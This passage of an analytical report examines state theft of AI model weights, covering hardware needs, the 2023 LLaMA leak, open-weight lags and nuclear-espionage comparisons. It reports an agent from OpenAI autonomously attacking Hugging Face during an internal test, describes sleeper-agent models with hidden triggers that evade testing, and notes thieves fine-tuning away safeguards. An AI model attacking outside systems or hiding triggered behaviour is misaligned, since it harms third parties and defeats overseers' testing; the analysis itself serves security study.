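The holder also needs serving software, which loads the weights, divides the work among chips and handles requests from many users. Free programs do this for published architectures. If an unreleased model has an unusual architecture, those programs may not run it, and the holder's engineers would have to write the missing parts. A state with its own AI companies could probably do that in weeks, though no public case confirms it.

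A model alone only produces text. To make it an agent that can work through a task by itself, developers connect it to a program that carries out its commands, such as to run code or open a file, and returns the results to it. Such programs are freely available. A model may work less well with unfamiliar tools than with those used in its training, so a copied agent could start out somewhat weaker than the original.

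Putting a copied model to use depends little on the original developer's tacit knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the know-how behind a model as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, while the weights are a discrete set of files. Someone who wants to run the model needs the files far more than the know-how.

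### A model with one trillion parameters

If a model has one trillion weights, often called parameters, and each takes up one byte, the files total one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them over a connection that carries 100 million bits per second would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

To run the model at a useful speed, the holder has to fit the weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI computing. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory and its H200 has 141. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the files but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

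| Storage per weight | Size of files | Time to copy at 100 megabits per second | H100s needed | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 25 | 15 |
| 1 byte | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 13 | 8 |
| Half a byte | 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 7 | 4 |

These are minimum numbers, because the chips also need memory for the text that each user is working on. Eight H200s, which fit in one server, would hold the one-terabyte version with 128 gigabytes to spare.

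One server is enough to run the model, but an army would need many more. If a server produces 4,000 tokens per second in total and each agent needs 50, it can support 80 agents. Running 100,000 agents would take 1,250 servers, or 10,000 accelerators at eight per server.

A state's supply of chips limits how widely it can use a copied model. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* argues that a country such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. But an intelligence agency doesn't need to make a profit, and 80 capable AI agents might be enough for some of its work.

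### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers on February 24, 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the weights appeared on the web forum 4chan a week later. Users soon posted more copies on other sites, and Meta sent takedown requests.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since the leak |
|---|---|---|
| About March 3 | The weights appear on 4chan | 0 |
| March 10 | Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian developer, releases llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on a laptop | 7 |
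| March 11 | The software developer Simon Willison has the version with 13 billion parameters running on a laptop | 8 |
| March 12 | Another developer releases a simple installer | 9 |
| March 13 | The smallest version runs on a phone | 10 |
| March 13 | A Stanford laboratory announces Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions | 10 |

The delay before March 10 was mostly spent fitting the model onto cheap hardware. Llama.cpp stored each weight in about half a byte, which cut the 13-billion-parameter version to just under 8 gigabytes. People with data-center chips did not have to wait for llama.cpp. One user ran the largest version (65 billion parameters) on a single Nvidia A100.

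Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, had expected to wait a few more years to run such a model at home. But some of the early demonstrations were too slow to be useful. A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, took 10 seconds per token, so a 300-word page would have taken more than an hour. The first phone would have needed nearly three hours. Speeds improved quickly. By March 14, an older phone was producing a token every second, according to Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023). At that rate, the page would take about seven minutes.

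Alpaca shows how quickly others could adapt LLaMA. A Stanford team retrained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses at a cost of less than $600, and reported that the result behaved much like one of OpenAI's commercial models. Stanford may have had Meta's permission to use the weights, so Alpaca is better evidence of how easy LLaMA was to adapt than of what the leak made possible.

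LLaMA was an easy case in other ways too. Meta had already published the code (Replicate, *Week 3 of LLaMA*, 2023), so outsiders did not have to work out the architecture. Even the largest version was small compared with a trillion-parameter model, which no laptop of the time could have held.

### Large open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

Much larger models have since gone into use almost as quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on January 20, 2025. Microsoft was offering it to cloud customers by January 29, and Amazon followed on January 30. Both companies already had huge data centers, so they needed only to install the model and test it.

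In June 2026 another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. Two outside security firms had tested it by June 25, about a week after its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Axios rated its abilities as an agent close to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at roughly half the running cost. teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* described GLM-5.2 as becoming more popular in Silicon Valley, but gave no number of users.

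A thief would probably need longer than these intervals to put an unreleased model to use. A developer that publishes weights wants people to use them, so it normally supplies the architecture and instructions, and can help the makers of serving software prepare before the release. A thief gets none of that help and has to keep the work secret.

### From running to fielding

A team can have a working model without being prepared to run it as a public service. Stanford closed its public demonstration of Alpaca on March 21, 2023, eight days after announcing the model. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the team's reasons as "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters".

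Before relying on a copied model, an army would still need to install it on secure networks, connect it to the army's data, test how often it makes mistakes and teach people when to trust it. Soviet factories often took years to put imported machines into operation, even when the machines already worked.

The best-known military project based on an open-weight model is ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, built it on an early version of LLaMA with 13 billion parameters. They described it in a June 2024 paper, which Reuters reported on that November, but did not say whether it was in service. The paper appeared about 16 months after Meta first released LLaMA, but the researchers may have started late, so this is not a good measure of how long the work took.

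Chinese military hospitals adopted DeepSeek's models faster. In March 2025, about two months after R1's release, the South China Morning Post reported that one hospital had approved a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version to suggest treatment plans to doctors. This is closer to fielding, but approval doesn't show how many doctors used the model, and advising doctors requires much less integration than controlling weapons.

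A small team of experts can move faster still. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and five days later, according to Lawfare, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. Hugging Face had investigated with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so none of the attacker's data left the company, as commenters on its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) noted. The company had therefore put GLM-5.2 to serious use within about a month of the model's release.

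That case is civilian, but state hackers work in similar conditions. They are already trained, work in small groups and can try a new tool without equipping a whole army. Open-source agents have already taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to researchers at the security company Dream cited in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). For hacking, the gap between running a model and fielding it could be weeks.

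### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of December 5, 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). RAND counted one known leak of such a model by 2024, LLaMA, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral, but neither is known to have involved espionage.

Some reports about Chinese companies concern distillation, which means training a different model on a target model's answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes a September 2026 warning about distillation from the National Security Agency and two other American agencies. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding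 10000 vulnerabilities are the same ones*. A company that distills a model doesn't get the original weights and still has to train its own model, so its conversion time includes work that a thief with the weights could skip.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three of RAND's five-level security scale. A company at level three can keep out criminals but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had conceded that its safeguards did not cover the most sophisticated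 state attackers, and that no other frontier developer's did either.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, who wants the companies to improve protection by isolating their systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can see. Those measures could slow the development of new models.

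CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. The break-in shows that OpenAI's defenses had gaps, but not that anyone has used one to copy a model.

A successful theft might also stay secret for a long time. Copying files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice, and the thief has reason to keep quiet. Fuchs gave away the design of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and Britain did not arrest him until 1950. With a similar delay, a theft in 2024 would stay hidden until 2029, when the stolen model would probably be long out of date.

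## How stolen AI weights differ from stolen weapons designs

Writers on AI often use the atomic bomb to explain what a theft of model weights would mean. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine that the Nazis had obtained "an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made in Los Alamos". No spy in the weapons cases delivered anything like that. Fuchs supplied a description of a bomb, and the Soviet Union still needed four years to build one.

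| | Stolen weapon or design | Stolen model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Making a copy | A factory has to build each one | Copying the files takes hours or days |
| Scarce input | Plutonium, engines or precision parts | Chips to run the model |
| What the thief learns | How the weapon works, but often not how to make it | The architecture, but little about the training |
| Time before newer versions overtake it | Usually years | Often months |
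| Help with the next generation | Indirect, through the factories' experience | The model can do some of the research |
| Checking the copy | Measurements, calculations and a test | Immediate tests, which can miss hidden behavior |

### The nuclear comparison and its critics

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, mostly about arms races, treaties and safety rules, though a few discuss espionage. Hatz cites a 2022 study of the Manhattan Project in which Ord argued that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, so rival AI teams would stay close behind. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, also make the comparison with Los Alamos, but think a modern AI project would need even stricter security, partly because anyone with unrestricted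 access to the weights could easily copy them.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons for three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, and it requires no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Its value also rises gradually with performance, so an outdated model does not change a country's standing as even the crudest atomic bomb does. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published a similar objection, that AI development is spread across too many companies and countries to contain the way nuclear technology can be.

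These critics mainly argue against governing AI like a nuclear weapon. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The critics' most relevant points for espionage are about the supply of chips and how models lose value as better ones appear.

### An exact copy that still needs chips

A copied AI model avoids the manufacturing problems that delayed the Tu-4 and Chinese jet engines. It also needs no spare parts and never wears out.

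A country that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, much as a country that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. But a country without enough of either material can't build a bomb, while one with few chips can still run the model for fewer users. Chips also last for years and can run later models, whereas a bomb uses up its fuel. Horowitz and Kahn argue that chips are hard to withhold, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. China could still be short of chips despite the smuggling, however, and they acknowledge that one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips.

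Chips matter more when a model has to reason at length. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a future in which developers improve results mainly by using more computation per task, rather than by training larger models. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can complete only 1 percent as many tasks. A thief would still avoid the cost of training, but would have to spend much more to run the model on the scale of a leading company.

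The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* suggests that China might get around a chip shortage by using a stolen model's answers to train smaller models that need fewer chips. DeepSeek did this with its own R1. The smaller models would probably lose some of the original's ability, and training them would take time. A thief with plenty of chips could skip that step.

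### A product without its recipe

Training produces a model's weights, but the weights don't record how it was done. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks they reveal the model's architecture but not much else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind the model. How much a thief learns probably depends on the innovation. An engineer might recognize a new kind of layer from the structure of the weights, but not a better way of choosing training text.

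The weight files do not include the training data, the code that ran the training or the records of failed experiments. Banerjee describes a possible exception. If a company trained a model on its internal documents, a thief might get some of the company's secrets by asking the model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a method that a rival could steal without the weights. In this technique, developers use people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run and would have needed its own chips, data and engineers, but it could have improved every model it trained afterward. Stolen methods are therefore more like the milling machines that the Soviet Union bought from Toshiba, which could make propellers for one submarine after another.

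A 2021 essay on nuclear espionage and AI pointed out that spies also cannot easily steal what researchers call taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing. The essay quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described how an experienced adviser judges a proposed problem's importance and difficulty in a split second. Students develop this judgment over years of working with such people.

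The same essay argued that spying would matter less if AI improved mainly through larger models, because there would be fewer secret ideas to steal. That is reasonable for ideas, but stealing weights would matter more, because larger models cost more to train and a thief who copies the weights avoids that cost.

Anyone who holds a stolen model can still change it a good deal through fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can be cheap, as Stanford's team showed with Alpaca. Banerjee expects thieves to use it to remove a model's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), thieves would also be free of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

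Further training can sometimes make a model much more capable at low cost, but only if whoever has it knows what to train it on and how. Absorptive capacity therefore matters for improving a copied model, though it matters little for running one.

### How quickly the weights age

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of environments that people can solve, show how fast the best models can improve. In March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Weights stolen from the best model in March would have been far behind on this test by November.

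A single test can exaggerate the change, because a model that narrowly misses a solution may score no better than one that fails completely. The gap between Astra's two scores also came from the setup, not the weights. A thief might therefore get more out of an old model by using better software, or get less out of a new one without its developer's tools.

Ord estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level has been falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, weights that would cost $100 million to reproduce when stolen would cost $25 million a year later and about $6 million after two years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate the gain from better methods alone at about threefold a year. The two figures are compatible because Ord's also includes cheaper computing.

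An old model can still do everything it could do when new, and for some purposes that is enough. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber abilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Even so, researchers used the Chinese model GLM 5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

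A holder with spare chips can also make up for some of a model's age by letting it work longer on each task. As a rule of thumb, Ord treats a tenfold increase in computation per task as equivalent to about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training computation. But many models' results stop improving after a certain point.

Weapons and AI models both become outdated, but stolen weights may be usable sooner than a stolen weapons design. The Soviet Union spent about five years of the B-29's useful life copying it. Someone who steals new weights may have them running within weeks, while the model is still close to the best available.

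### The most time a theft can save

Suppose a country steals a model in January, and its own researchers would have had an equally good one by October. The theft can bring that level of AI forward by nine months at most. Any time spent putting the copy to use reduces the saving:

time saved = time needed to match the model without the theft − time needed to put the copy to use

If installation and testing take a month, the theft saves eight months. No improvement in the thief's technique could raise the saving above nine.

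The research organization Epoch AI estimates how far Chinese models trail American ones. Anyone with enough chips can also wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, so the lag between open and closed models is another guide to the most time that stealing weights could save. *How far behind are open models?* measures that lag separately on public tests and on private ones, whose questions are not published.

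| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight behind closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

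The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, even by accident. But a new open-weight model can sometimes close much of the gap at once. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Someone who had stolen the weights of Opus 4.8 would have had little reason to use them instead of Kimi-K3.

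These lags mostly describe released models, so stealing a model before its release could save more time. If a rival would match a model seven months after its release, and thieves took it three months before its release, the theft would save the rival at most ten months.

The measured lags also reflect distillation, or training on another model's answers. In their September 2026 advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation considerably shortens Chinese developers' work, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. Without distillation, Chinese companies would presumably be further behind. But a company that failed to steal the weights could still use distillation, so the measured lag is the fairer baseline for estimating how much time theft would save. If American companies managed to stop distillation, the same theft would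 save more time.

A state with chips but no serious AI industry might never match a frontier model by itself, but at present it can expect to download a similar one within months, so stealing the weights would probably save it only that long. If developers stopped publishing strong models, a theft could save it years.

### Helping to build the next model

Unlike a stolen bomber, a stolen AI model can help design its successor by writing code, analyzing experiments and producing training data. Some other stolen goods have also helped their new owners make things, as when Soviet factories used diverted Western machines to make electronics. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would do little for China, but that stealing a model able to automate AI research could wipe out the American lead.

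Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, shows how a model can help produce a better one. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to find stronger ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favored, and repeated the process with the improved network. Ord thinks a similar cycle might lead to very rapid progress in language models. It should work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results.

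There is already some evidence that AI speeds up AI development. The American agencies report that the Chinese company MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help develop its own software. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI earlier, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one leading laboratory.

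A thief might gain less than that laboratory. AI can only speed up part of the work, and experiments still have to wait for chips. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a stolen model makes coding and analysis five times as fast, and these normally take up 60 percent of a project's time. The project then goes about 1.9 times as fast, so nine months of work takes a little under five. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40 percent would take as long as before.

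Stealing a model generally cannot save a thief more time than the thief would have needed to match it, even if the model speeds up research. The table assumes that a rival would match the stolen model in nine months, and that building a successor with such a model's help takes another six.

| Course | Has a model as good as the stolen one | Has the successor | Time saved on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
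| No theft | Month 9 | Month 15 | None |
| Theft, and the rival already has the necessary methods | Month 0 | Month 6 | 9 months |
| Theft, but the rival first needs four months to learn the methods | Month 0 | Month 10 | 5 months |

The theft lets the rival start work on the successor nine months early, but its own model would have given it the same help later, and by then it would also have known how to train such a model. The theft could save more than nine months only if the rival's position would have worsened in the meantime, for example because new export controls cut off its chip supply.

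Nine months may still matter much more for AI than it did for a bomber. If AI research is accelerating, a lead of the same length means a growing difference in ability. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of only months in highly advanced AI could decide a military contest.

Whoever steals the weights of a model that is good at research might also get some of the taste that, according to the 2021 essay, spies could not easily steal. Fuchs could tell the Soviet Union what the Los Alamos physicists had designed, but he could not give it their judgment.

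### Whether a thief could trust the copy

Someone with stolen weights can begin testing them as soon as the model runs, whereas the Soviet physicists spent years checking the American bomb design before they could test it. If the company has released the same model, the thief can also compare the two versions' answers. Testing would quickly reveal a damaged file or a crude fake.

Hidden behavior is harder to find in a model than in a weapons design, because nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads a drawing. The Cipher Brief describes "sleeper agent" models that researchers built to seem harmless in evaluations and misbehave later. It presents them as a way for China to sabotage American systems, but an American developer could use the same method against thieves. Banerjee suggests a milder version, in which a secret phrase triggers a distinctive response. If someone offered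 the stolen model to the public, the original developer could enter the phrase to prove where it came from.

Testing is a weak defense against rare triggers. If a fault appears on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. Random tests would almost certainly never include a long secret phrase used as a trigger.

A developer has good reason not to plant a harmful trigger in a model that it also sells, since a customer might set it off. Distillation is easier to sabotage because the developer can target the copier. The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, which would worsen a model trained on those answers without affecting other users.

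How long distrust would delay a thief depends on what the thief wants from the model. A programmer can check the code the model writes before using it, and a hacker can see whether an attack works. An army that wanted to connect the model to weapons would have to test it for much longer, and even then could not rule out a hidden fault. The army could run the model on an isolated network and have people review its decisions, but the reviews would take time.
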